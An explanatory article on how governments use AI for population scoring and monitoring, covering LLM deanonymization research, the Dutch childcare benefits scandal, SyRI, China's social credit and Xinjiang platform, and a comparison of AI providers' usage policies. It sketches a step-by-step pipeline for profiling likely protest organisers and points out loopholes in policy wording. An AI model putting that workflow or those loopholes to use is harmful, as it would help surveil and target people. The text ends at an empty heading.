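# How AI developers should handle governments that want population scoring or monitoring tools

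## What are population scoring and monitoring tools, and how do governments get AI for them?

Population scoring means giving each person in a large group a score, rank or label, based on data about their behaviour or traits, for officials to act on. Population monitoring means collecting or analysing the communications, movements, associations or online activity of many people who are not individually suspected of anything. Governments did both long before artificial intelligence, but they can now also buy general-purpose AI models. These are above all large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which learn from enormous quantities of text to read and write ordinary prose. The companies that develop them have to decide which of these uses to permit, and governments do not always accept their decisions.

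One example of scoring is an algorithm that the UK Ministry of Justice uses to predict people's risk of reoffending, according to Computer Weekly, a British technology news outlet. An example of monitoring is a US programme from early 2025 that news reports called "AI-fueled Catch and Revoke". Privacy International, a London charity that campaigns against state and corporate surveillance, describes it in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) as a review of student visa holders' social media accounts. The programme reportedly covered these visa holders as a class, so officials needed no particular reason to look at any one student.

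Investigating a named suspect works the other way, starting with a person and then gathering that person's data. US foreign intelligence rules allow both methods. Under a law known as Section 702, the National Security Agency (NSA) starts with a specific foreigner abroad and collects communications through a "selector", such as that person's phone number. Executive Order 12333 also permits bulk collection with no target. According to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, the NSA used one such programme to record virtually every mobile phone call made in the Bahamas and kept each for 30 days. Most people whose data is held in bulk are of no intelligence interest. When Britain's rules on "bulk personal datasets" became public, a Privacy International lawyer told The Intercept (2016) that the agencies themselves admitted this.

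"Social scoring" is the practice banned by Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act, and it covers much less than population scoring. "Mass domestic surveillance" is population monitoring aimed at people within the government's own jurisdiction, but contracts and company policies define it in different ways. The Pentagon does not count its bulk purchases of Americans' data as mass domestic surveillance, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*.

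### What a language model adds to older software

Police and intelligence agencies could link databases well before language models existed. The US company Palantir sells a platform, Gotham, that combines many streams of data, and the US immigration agency ICE has used another Palantir tool to link government and commercial records. These tools mostly match records by a shared identifier, such as a name or telephone number. Staff first have to sort the information into categories, which is easier for a phone bill than for a long, rambling post about a neighbour.

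A language model can read posts as written, in many languages, and make some sense of slang and allusion that keyword searches miss. Just Security gives the example of an analyst who asks a model who is organising a protest. The model can bring up a person whose messages never contain the word "protest", without anyone typing that person's name. In *AI and Spying* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which records where people went and whom they met, from spying, which records what they said, and predicts an era of mass spying.

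Sorting people by what they write has also become easy. Developers used to need large sets of hand-labelled examples to build a text classifier, a program that puts documents into categories. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could already classify text acceptably from a few examples. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) recounts an early warning that governments might use this ability at scale to identify political dissent.

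The best measurements are of how well AI can link records that share no identifier. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn pages. They removed the names and links, then gave an AI agent with web search a description of each person based on their forum posts. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours.

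The researchers, one of whom works at Anthropic, then built a more controlled version with four stages. A model extracts facts from each person's posts, a search by similarity of meaning finds likely matches among many candidates, and a model reasons over the shortlist. The system then names someone only if its confidence score is high enough. With the threshold set so that 99% of the names it gave were right, it linked 45.1% of the Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles. An adaptation of the best-known older technique linked 0.1%. Most of the improvement came from the reasoning stage, since extraction and search alone linked only 4.4%.

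Those figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. People who once linked their own profiles are easier to find than people who hide, as the researchers acknowledge, and every user in that test had a true match in the pool. On the harder task of matching people across different film forums on Reddit, the system found only 2.8% of matches at the same threshold. But a government usually holds files that no outside researcher could obtain.

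Given records about one person, a model will also write a readable page on that person's habits, friends and opinions. During a dispute with the Pentagon over this use, Anthropic warned in a public statement that AI can turn "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". The company had its own position to defend, but the experiments by Lermen and colleagues also suggest that AI can do this.

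A skilled investigator could do all of this. Lermen and colleagues say their system relied on clues that a person would also recognise, and that the change is in the cost. Schneier, citing a law review article by Gregory Brazeal, notes that the cost of human labour used to limit how much of the public a state could watch. At $1 to $4 each, a million profiles would cost roughly $1 million to $4 million. If investigators did the work instead, at three hours per profile, it would occupy about 1,700 people for a year.

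### From raw data to a list of names

Suppose the Office of Civic Order, an invented agency in a country of two million adults, wants to know who is likely to organise protests against a fuel tax. It has no suspects, but it has access to other departments' files, whatever residents post online, and commercially available information, meaning personal data that anyone, including a government, can buy from data brokers. Phone locations are the standard example. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, according to press reports collected by Just Security. Several branches of the US military have also reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. US agencies make such purchases without a warrant.

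The office might then proceed as follows.

1. It gathers a year of public posts, the benefit and visa files, and a year of phone locations from a broker.
2. A language model reads every post and file and fills in the same short form for each: likely age, district, job, opinions, people mentioned.
3. The model compares the forms. It links a pseudonymous account to a benefits file because both mention night shifts at the same bus depot and a daughter with asthma, and it records how sure it is.
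4. An analyst describes, in a paragraph with a few examples, what an organiser looks like, and the model grades every adult from 0 to 100.
5. For the 500 highest grades, the model writes a paragraph on each person, covering where they go, whom they know and what they have written about the tax.

The office monitors its population in the first three steps and begins scoring it in the fourth. An official who sees only the finished list may wrongly assume that it came from 500 investigations.

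The list would probably be inaccurate. If 2,000 of the two million adults are organisers, and the model flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 1,800 organisers and 19,980 other people. Only about one flagged person in twelve is then an organiser. Keeping the 500 people with the highest grades helps only if the grades are accurate, which the office has little means of checking. Just Security points out that with predictions of this kind, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something else intervened if a flagged person never does the thing predicted.

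### Who supplies the model

The provider is the organisation that develops and supplies a model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, here usually a government agency. A state customer is any government body that uses a model, or a contractor acting for one. Providers publish usage policies, which set out what customers may use the models for. How to divide responsibility between providers and deployers is politically contested. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have less power and fewer resources. Schools and small councils fit that description better than a defence ministry, which can be more powerful than the provider.

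How much a provider controls depends a great deal on how the model reaches the agency. There are five main routes.

| Route | How the model reaches the agency | What the provider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The agency signs with the provider and uses the model on servers that the provider runs. | The provider sets terms, operates the model and can close the account. |
| Commercial cloud | The agency rents the model through a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services. | The provider chooses which model to offer and on what terms, while the cloud company usually runs the servers and manages the account. |
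| Integrator | A contractor builds the model into its own product and sells that product to the agency. | The provider can bind the contractor and cut off its access, but usually has no agreement with the agency itself. |
| Air-gapped network | The agency runs the model on a network with no connection to the internet, so the provider receives no usage data. | The provider controls the model's training and the contract terms before delivery, and afterwards little beyond the updates it agrees to supply. |
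| Downloaded open weights | The agency copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and runs them on its own machines. | The provider controls the training and the licence, and the agency can retrain the model to remove its refusals. |

In practice, governments combine these routes. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that the Pentagon has offered contracts worth $200 million to companies including Anthropic, Google and xAI. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Under such a deal, a provider can have a direct contract with the government but be unable to see what happens on the network. In August 2026 a top NSA official said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta,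 2026).

Civilian departments buy the same technology for routine administration, which puts providers in an awkward position. The UK government has signed agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic to improve public services. One of its own tools, Consult, uses an OpenAI model to sort thousands of public responses to government consultations by theme. Much the same operation becomes population monitoring when it is applied to social media posts with names attached, and a model can do both jobs with the same technical abilities.

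### What intelligence agencies do with AI

Intelligence agencies are willing to talk publicly about AI in general terms. In GCHQ's 2026 annual lecture, the director of the British electronic intelligence agency described "embedding frontier AI deeper into our operations", in part to translate foreign languages and "find needles in haystacks", Professional Security reported. The NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to finish "much faster" the analytical tasks that now take days or weeks, according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

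In November 2026, Privacy International published the fullest outside review of how the agencies may be using AI. It judges that they are likely using AI to summarise, translate, gauge sentiment and build profiles, and that the tools can probably also map relationships, track and predict people's movements, and pick out intelligence targets. The charity is more concerned about a likely move from checking known threats to predicting unknown ones, which its companion article, *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?*, compares to giving up spearfishing for trawling.

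Much of this is inference, as the charity acknowledges. British freedom-of-information law gives the public no access to the agencies' records, so the researchers relied on leaks, speeches, tenders and policy papers, and on analogies with police forces and foreign agencies. Their review makes a good case that the agencies have the means and motive to analyse whole populations with AI, but it cannot establish how often they do so, which populations they analyse, or whose models they use.

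One official with access to the secret material has reported more reassuring findings, though about two much smaller agencies. In *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, Brendan Horsley (2026), found that the country's two intelligence services had approached AI cautiously and that neither relied on its outputs for decisions. They used it to speed up slow work, such as triaging large or unstructured data for human analysts. This is only partly reassuring, because triage determines which people an analyst ever looks at. A human can make every decision and still work from a list that a model drew up. The public summary omits how the systems work, as the law requires, and the services had not finished their framework for judging AI risks when it appeared in June 2026.

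## What have state scoring and monitoring systems done to people?

The Netherlands has the fullest public record of what can happen after a computer picks out people for investigation. The Dutch tax administration also pays childcare benefit, which covers part of the cost of a nursery or childminder. Between 2004 and 2019, it stopped many parents' benefits and ordered them to repay the full amount, sometimes over the smallest mistakes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Staff labelled many of these parents fraudsters and shared their details with other departments. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

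### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration used software to rate how risky each application was. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a model that learned from earlier cases and used whether the applicant was Dutch as an input. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but could not see why they had scored so highly. The system also used dual nationality to classify people automatically, which the privacy regulator found unnecessary, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines under EU privacy law. The administration should have deleted the dual nationality data in January 2014 but still held it for 1.4 million people in May 2018, Compliance Week reported. The regulator fined it €2.75 million.

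A high score cost a family money only through the rules that officials applied afterwards. *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (Statistics Netherlands, 2022) describes these rules. Under an "all or nothing" rule, a family with a missing signature or a partly unpaid parental contribution had to repay the whole year's benefit. Under an "80/20" approach, staff dealt with parents in groups, so innocent families could face intensive checks. Parents whom officials judged guilty of intent or gross negligence could not get a suitable payment plan. Even a fair and accurate model would have done great damage under these rules, and this model's use of nationality affected which families had to face them.

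The state has since tried to compensate the victims. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and the recovery agency had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Victims receive damages of 25% of the amount at stake, plus €500 for every half-year the problem lasted, with a minimum of €30,000. The average award is about €40,400, and 1,864 parents received more than €90,000. The budget for the recovery operation is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

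The number of recognised victims is a poor measure of how many people the system harmed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven insiders and internal emails, reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) explains how this could happen. The agency accepted parents whose benefit had stopped without a warning letter, and it believed parents who said no letter had come. Records of the letters existed, but the responsible politicians blocked their use. The ministry did not explicitly deny the report, and said that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. If NRC is right, the true figure is at most about 24,000 parents. That would still be a very large number, and it includes people harmed by the repayment rules whether or not a risk score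 had singled them out.

### Did the scandal cost parents their children?

Authorities placed 1,675 of the victims' nearly 60,000 children (a little under 3%) outside the home, according to GGZ Totaal's *Toeslagenaffaire 1675 uithuisgeplaatste kinderen 555 zijn nog steeds niet thuis*. Two official inquiries reached very different conclusions about the cause.

Statistics Netherlands studied just under 5,000 parents whose trouble in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal began between 2012 and 2018. It checked whether a court had ordered child protection measures, such as supervision of the family, in the following three years. Even before the tax administration acted against them, the victims had more such orders than other families receiving the benefit. More of the victims were single parents or had low incomes, so the statisticians also compared them with similar families who were not victims.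 They found no evidence in that comparison that the scandal had led to extra orders.

The Hamer Commission, an independent inquiry, heard from parents and children. In its report, published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, the commission concluded that the wrongful demands for repayment played a large part in the removal of children from their homes. It also found that many of the removals could have been avoided if someone had noticed the families' debt and stress earlier. Benito Walker, a student who sat on the commission, told Universiteit Leiden (2025) that things got worse even in families that already had problems.

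The two findings can be reconciled. Matching is a good way to estimate an average effect, but the statisticians had no data on how much each family had to repay, so a €1,500 demand counted the same as one for €50,000. Court orders are also rare enough that a study of this size might miss a modest increase. Interviews can show how debt led to one family's breakdown, but not what would have happened to that family without the debt. Statistics Netherlands itself says that individual families may have lost control of their lives in this way. Most likely, some parents did lose their children because of the scandal, but it did not change the average rate of court orders much.

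EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* (2026) reports that children from families affected by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal who were removed from their homes still do not know the exact grounds for their removal, although researchers at the University of Groningen have been ready for years to investigate. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a set of parliamentary questions by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026).

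### A blacklist and a risk model

The same tax administration kept a list of suspected fraudsters, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), that did not depend on a model. An anonymous tip from an angry neighbour or a jealous ex could be enough to put someone on it, and nobody could get off it, according to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*. The list covered about 270,000 people (DutchNews.nl, 2022). An internal investigation found that staff were told to use nationality and appearance as signs of fraud risk, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

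In April 2022 the privacy regulator fined the tax administration €3.7 million for six violations. The largest part, €1 million, was for keeping the list without a legal basis, and €750,000 was for incorrect and outdated entries, according to EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022). The regulator's chairman said that it had "turned lives upside down", but the fine was for mishandling data and doesn't measure how much being on the list harmed each person.

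SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a more careful design, and it still ended in court. The Dutch social affairs ministry ran it to detect benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The Hague District Court (2020) set out how it worked:

1. Agencies such as a city council and the tax administration asked the minister for a joint project in a particular area.
2. They supplied files from up to 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts, education, benefits and health insurance status.
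3. A separate foundation replaced names and addresses with codes, linked the files and checked them against a set of risk indicators.
4. Each indicator carried points, with more points for rarer circumstances. Anyone whose total passed a preset threshold became a potential hit.
5. The foundation decoded the hits, and analysts at the labour inspectorate decided which deserved a "risk report". Agencies could use a report for up to two years.

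Nobody told the people concerned that a report on them existed, although they could ask.

The court agreed that the state needed to fight fraud and might use new technology to do so, but it could not accept the secrecy. The law did not disclose the indicators, the model or the method of analysis, so people could not defend themselves and judges could not check for discrimination. The ministry had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk of links based on poverty or immigration background, though it did not find that such discrimination had occurred. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants.

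The judgment is therefore limited evidence of harm, and equally limited evidence that SyRI worked. The state cited €153 million in social security fraud and between half a billion and a billion euros in welfare fraud. The claimants did not dispute these sums, but they are how much fraud the state believed there was, not how much SyRI caught. The claimants argued that the projects had produced nothing, and the judges ruled that the state did not have to prove effectiveness in advance. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban on social scoring refer to both the childcare and SyRI cases, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

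### China's social credit system

Researchers who have read the official documents describe China's social credit system as a loose collection of blacklists, company records and local experiments, covered by a plan that the central government issued in 2014. Many Western accounts instead describe a single score that follows every citizen and determines what that person may do. Drinhausen and Brussee (2021), in *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, found that the system mainly targeted businesses, and that much of it enforced existing rules on matters such as food safety and unpaid taxes.

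Some Chinese cities experimented with points. In Rongcheng, on the east coast, residents started with 1,000 points and could gain or lose them through their conduct. Sesame Credit, which foreign reporters most often mistook for a national score, is a commercial product of the payments company Ant.

The part of China's social credit system with the clearest effect on individuals is a blacklist of people who have not obeyed a court judgment, usually an order to pay a debt. The courts bar them from buying plane tickets and seats on high-speed trains. Official figures showed 17.5 million refused attempts to buy plane tickets and 5.5 million to buy train tickets by the end of 2018. These figures count every refusal, and one person can be refused many times. The government advertised them as a success, and they don't show how many people on the list could not pay or were there by mistake.

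Public opinion of China's social credit systems is hard to measure. In *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, Genia Kostka (2019) surveyed more than 2,200 internet users in China and found that about 80% approved of the systems. An online survey in an authoritarian state may well overstate approval, and it leaves out people who are offline. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) found in an experiment that students' support fell significantly when they were told how the system could be used for repression. Approval may therefore be high partly because people had not heard about this use.

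### The platform in Xinjiang

The worst documented harm comes from Xinjiang, the region in north-west China that is home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and official visits, and flags people for investigation. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) is based on reverse engineering a copy of the police app that feeds the platform. The app prompted officials to record details from blood type to car colour. It listed 36 types of people who needed attention, including those who avoided the front door, used unusually large amounts of electricity or enthusiastically collected money or materials for mosques. It also treated 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

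A leaked bulletin in the *China Cables* (2019), published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, shows some of what police did with the results, which the app's code cannot show. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for the detention camps, and criminally detained another 706. Human Rights Watch (2020) studied a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees in Aksu prefecture and found that most had come under suspicion for lawful behaviour.

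China's government has called the leaked papers fabrications and says its measures stopped terrorism. In March 2019 it said the region had gone more than two years without an attack. There had been attacks in earlier years, some of them deadly, but mass detention, a heavy police presence and tight control of movement began at about the same time as the platform, so the absence of attacks cannot be attributed to the software. The software was also not the only cause of the detentions. Officials set quotas and wrote the criteria, and the list of suspects did so much harm because almost anyone on it could be sent to a camp without a trial.

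The platform also depended on a great deal of human labour, with officials going from door to door and typing residents' answers into forms. A language model could now do part of that work by reading people's messages.

### Facial recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy*, the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) tested whether Chinese local governments buy surveillance technology in response to unrest, and whether the technology works. They counted 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 in a database of news reports and matched them with records of almost three million government contracts. Purchases of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras rose significantly in the quarter after an episode in the same area.

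Measuring the effect on later protest was harder, because governments buy more cameras where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make the cameras appear to have no effect on protest, or even to cause it. The economists instead used the weather, which affects how likely protests are and which local governments can't control. In areas that had already bought more facial recognition, weather that favoured protest led to fewer protests than it did elsewhere.

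This is strong evidence that the technology, or something that came with it, discouraged people from protesting. It is weaker evidence about which of the two was responsible, since an area that spends heavily on cameras probably also spends heavily on police. The protest counts also depend on news reports, so if officials in well-equipped areas were better at suppressing news, part of the decline would be in reporting. The data also can't identify the people harmed, who are those who would have gone to a protest but stayed home.

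### What people stop reading and saying

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how much internet traffic the agency collected. His disclosures gave researchers a date when millions of people learned at once that they might be watched.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tracked traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, over 32 months. After the Snowden revelations, views fell by roughly 20 to 30%, and the long-term trend turned from rising to falling. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) examined 282 Google search terms in eleven countries. Searches fell for terms that people had rated as more likely to get a user into trouble with the US government. In other countries, searches on personally sensitive subjects fell too.

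Both studies infer cause from timing. Public interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news, and some readers may have kept reading with tools that hide their identity. Because two different kinds of data agree, a real effect is likely, but its size is uncertain.

In an experiment reported in *Under Surveillance*, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some participants that the government monitors online activity. Among those who thought such monitoring was justified, the reminder made people less willing to voice an opinion they believed was unpopular. The experiment used a questionnaire, so it measured what people said they would do rather than what they did.

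All three studies concern the effect of knowing that one is being watched. A secret programme will not scare anyone away from reading an article, so publicity about surveillance does harm as well as good. In the SyRI case, the Hague judges made the related point that people who do not trust the state to protect their privacy become less willing to give it information.

### Do the tools catch criminals?

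The evidence is best for ordinary cameras. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 40 years of evaluations and found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. Facial recognition may do more to reduce violent crime. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Johnson and colleagues, 2024) compared 268 US cities and linked police adoption to lower rates of homicide and other serious violence. But cities choose when to adopt a tool and often change other things at the same time, so this result is suggestive at best.

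Scores for individuals have a worse record. Chicago's police used a model to list 426 people at the highest risk of involvement in a shooting, to try to prevent it. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared them with similar people and found that being on the list made no difference to a person's chance of being shot. It did raise the chance of arrest for a shooting, possibly because officers used the list to look for suspects in new cases. The pilot was small and officers had little guidance on what to do with the names, so a better-run programme might have done more good.

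The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, examined both bulk and targeted intelligence collection with access to classified files, which allows an unusually direct comparison. In January 2014 it reported on the NSA's bulk collection of records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Six months later it concluded that targeted collection under Section 702 had helped the government discover and disrupt terrorist plots.

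## What do AI companies' usage policies forbid, and what do they allow governments?

A usage policy is part of the contract between a provider and its customers. Customers accept it when they sign up. The provider can rewrite it at will and cut off anyone who breaks it. Read literally, the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic rule out most of what police in Xinjiang do with their monitoring platform. But both companies can grant government exceptions, which are contract terms that let a chosen state customer do what the policy forbids others to do.

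### How nine sets of rules compare

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have written detailed rules on scoring and surveillance. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. The April 2025 version of Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct covers both Microsoft's own services and the OpenAI models it hosts. Microsoft redesigned the code partly to fit the EU's AI Act, and several of OpenAI's clauses closely resemble the Act's list of banned practices.

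| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Bans classifying individuals by social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data | Bans scores for trustworthiness or social behaviour made "without notification or their consent" | Bans "social scoring or predictive profiling" that would lead to unfair or unfavourable treatment |
| Tracking | Bans monitoring or profiling people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation | Bans tracking people's movements, online activity, communications or associations without consent, including through older data | Bans unlawful tracking, and ongoing surveillance without valid consent |
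| Predictive policing | Bans predicting a person's crime risk solely from traits or profiling | Bans it by name, and bans suggesting whom to investigate or arrest | Bans crime-risk assessment based solely on profiling, but allows help with human assessments that already rest on objective facts |
| Biometric identification | Bans real-time remote identification in public places, and face databases without consent | Bans facial recognition that tracks people without consent | Bans facial recognition by US state and local police, and live use on police officers' mobile cameras anywhere |
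| Censorship for governments | No specific clause; bans interference with human rights | Bans picking out content for a government to censor | No specific clause |
| Government exceptions | Approves national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses case by case | May tailor restrictions in contracts with certain governments | Writes exceptions into individual rules |
| Enforcement | Monitors use, can withdraw access, hears appeals | Monitors use; can warn, slow, limit, suspend or end access | Can withdraw access at its sole discretion |

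Small differences between these clauses would matter to an agency like the invented Office of Civic Order, which searched posts and phone locations for protest organisers. OpenAI's tracking clause protects "private or sensitive" information, so the office could argue that public posts fall outside it. Anthropic's clause has no such limit and also covers data that others have already collected, such as a broker's phone locations. Anthropic also bans identifying the people behind pseudonymous accounts in order to surveil them.

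OpenAI and Microsoft forbid predictive policing based "solely" on a person's profile, so a police force that adds one past arrest can argue that the ban doesn't apply. Microsoft's outright ban on facial recognition covers state and local police in the United States but not federal agencies, although federal agencies must also follow its rule against tracking people without consent. Microsoft also allows authorities to infer sensitive traits, such as religion, if they act lawfully under judicial oversight in a country with "a fair and independent judiciary". Its code doesn't list the countries that qualify.

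The other six texts contain much less on these subjects. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has a short clause against monitoring people without their consent. Google uses both software and human reviewers to look for violations, according to its help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Amazon's rules come from its cloud division, AWS (2025). The company formerly called xAI is now SpaceXSI (2026). Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) comes from the leading French developer.

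Users of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 model are bound by the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*. Meta has also copied bans on social scoring and predictive policing from the EU's AI Act into the rules for its own AI products, according to Somantix Ledger's *Vol26, Issue 12 Smaller Changes*. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its open-weight V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that banned military use and any use that harms people because of their social behaviour or predicted personality. A month later it released a stronger reasoning model, R1, under the MIT licence, which permits any use, including by governments that want to score their residents.

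| | Scoring | Tracking and biometrics | Government exceptions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No clause; requires human supervision of automated decisions in areas such as welfare | Bans tracking without consent, and use of biometrics without legally required consent | May allow uses whose public benefits outweigh the harm | Software and human reviewers look for misuse |
| Amazon (AWS) | No clause; requires human oversight of decisions on matters such as benefits | Bans "unlawful" tracking, monitoring and identification | None in the policy | May investigate; customers must explain their intended uses on request |
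| SpaceXSI | No clause; bans high-stakes automated decisions about people | Bans stalking, doxing, espionage and violations of privacy | None in the policy | Can suspend or close accounts |
| Mistral AI | No clause | Bans content that violates privacy | None in the policy | Can suspend or close accounts |
| Meta (Llama 3) | No clause; bans unlawful discrimination in benefits | Bans inferring sensitive personal data without the consents that the law requires | Considers requests case by case | Invites reports of violations |
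| DeepSeek (R1) | No clause | No clause | None needed | None |

None of these six texts mentions predictive policing or censorship on a government's behalf. Amazon's ban on "unlawful" tracking adds little to the law of the customer's country, and a government can usually change that law. Mistral's policy does not apply to models that run on a customer's or partner's servers, where a security agency would normally want to run them.

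Agencies that use one company's model through another company's cloud have to follow both companies' policies. Anthropic's policy covers customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider, and Amazon's covers other companies' models on its service. AWS may also run automated checks for violations of the model provider's policy. An agency using Claude through AWS therefore has to follow Anthropic's stricter rules even though Amazon's wording is looser, unless the agency has a government exception.

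### One city's request under two policies

Suppose a city wants to give every adult resident a civic score from 0 to 100. It would use a model to produce each score, with a short explanation, from the city's own files, including unpaid fines, neighbours' complaints and volunteering records. The city would announce the scheme and write to every household, but nobody could opt out. It would use the scores to decide who moves up the waiting list for subsidised housing.

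OpenAI's policy lists "evaluation or classification of individuals based on their social behavior" among the things for which customers "may never" use its services. The ban applies even if a government informs residents or gets their consent. OpenAI mentions consent in other items on the list, including the one on face databases, so its absence here looks deliberate.

"Never" is not absolute, though, because OpenAI reserves the right to grant partners case-by-case exceptions to "certain restrictions" when a use benefits society. These exceptions cannot lift the rules on human judgement in high-stakes security and police decisions, or the bans on mass domestic surveillance and on evading the law or oversight. The policy does not list social scoring among these fixed limits, so OpenAI could in principle make an exception for the city. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update*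 (2026), express permissions in existing agreements also continue to apply.

The clause is also too broad to apply literally. Elsewhere in the policy, OpenAI requires human review of high-stakes decisions in employment and education, which implies that customers may use its models to evaluate job applicants and students. OpenAI's staff must therefore decide which evaluations violate the clause, and the city could argue that its score is an ordinary test of eligibility for housing. That argument would probably fail, because the score measures good behaviour, not need.

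The city's scheme has a much better chance of being allowed under Anthropic's policy, which bans customers from scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent". If this phrase is read like "without a hat or coat", which means with neither, the ban covers only scores made with neither notice nor consent. The city gives notice, so its scheme appears to comply. A stricter reader could say that the city needs both, or that a circular letter does not count as notification. The policy does not settle either point.

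Other clauses in Anthropic's policy would constrain the scheme. A qualified official with the authority to change the result would have to review each recommendation about public benefits, and residents would have to know that AI had produced it. If the city added social media posts or phone locations, the tracking clause would require residents' consent, not just notice. The city could not use low scores to suggest whom the police should investigate. It would have to obey local law, which in the EU includes the ban on social scoring. But a city outside the EU that used only its own files, notified every resident and had officials review each recommendation could reasonably claim that the published policy allowed it to score its whole population.

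Microsoft's rule depends on what happens to people after they are scored, so it would forbid the scheme because residents with low scores would wait longer for housing. Mistral has no rule that clearly applies. SpaceXSI's policy would forbid the scheme only if the scores automatically decided how long residents waited.

### How Anthropic's rules changed

Anthropic used to ban such scores outright. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) listed "social scoring" as a prohibited business use, with no condition about notice or consent. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, kept the ban unconditional. Anthropic added the condition sometime between then and November 2026. Its *Usage policy update* (2025), which summarised some of that year's changes, does not mention the condition.

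There is a good reason for some condition of this kind, since a flat ban would also cover taxi apps that let passengers rate drivers and online marketplaces that show which sellers are reliable. Notice works fairly well for these services because people who dislike the ratings can leave. It works less well for a city's score, because residents would have to move away to avoid it.

Anthropic has also changed its rules for police. In 2023 it banned every law enforcement use except back-office work and a few kinds of analysis, such as searches for missing persons, and allowed those only for US agencies. The 2024 version kept the list of permitted uses but no longer limited them to US agencies. In August 2025 Anthropic announced simpler wording and said that this "does not change what is allowed or prohibited".

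The current text no longer starts from a general ban on police use. It allows police any use it does not specifically forbid, which gives them more freedom with paperwork. But it restricts surveillance more than before. The 2024 version banned tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications. The current one extends this to associations, online activity and the analysis of old data, and also bans work that improves other surveillance tools.

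The Dutch childcare benefit model is a useful test of how well these rules would protect people. Anthropic requires a reviewer who can properly evaluate the model's output. The Dutch officials could not see why an application had scored highly, so their review would not have met this standard. Anthropic also bans discrimination by national origin. OpenAI requires human review of decisions about essential government services, but its usage policy does not define a good review. Neither company's rules would have covered the "all or nothing" demands for repayment, which caused much of the harm.

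### What does OpenAI allow security agencies to do?

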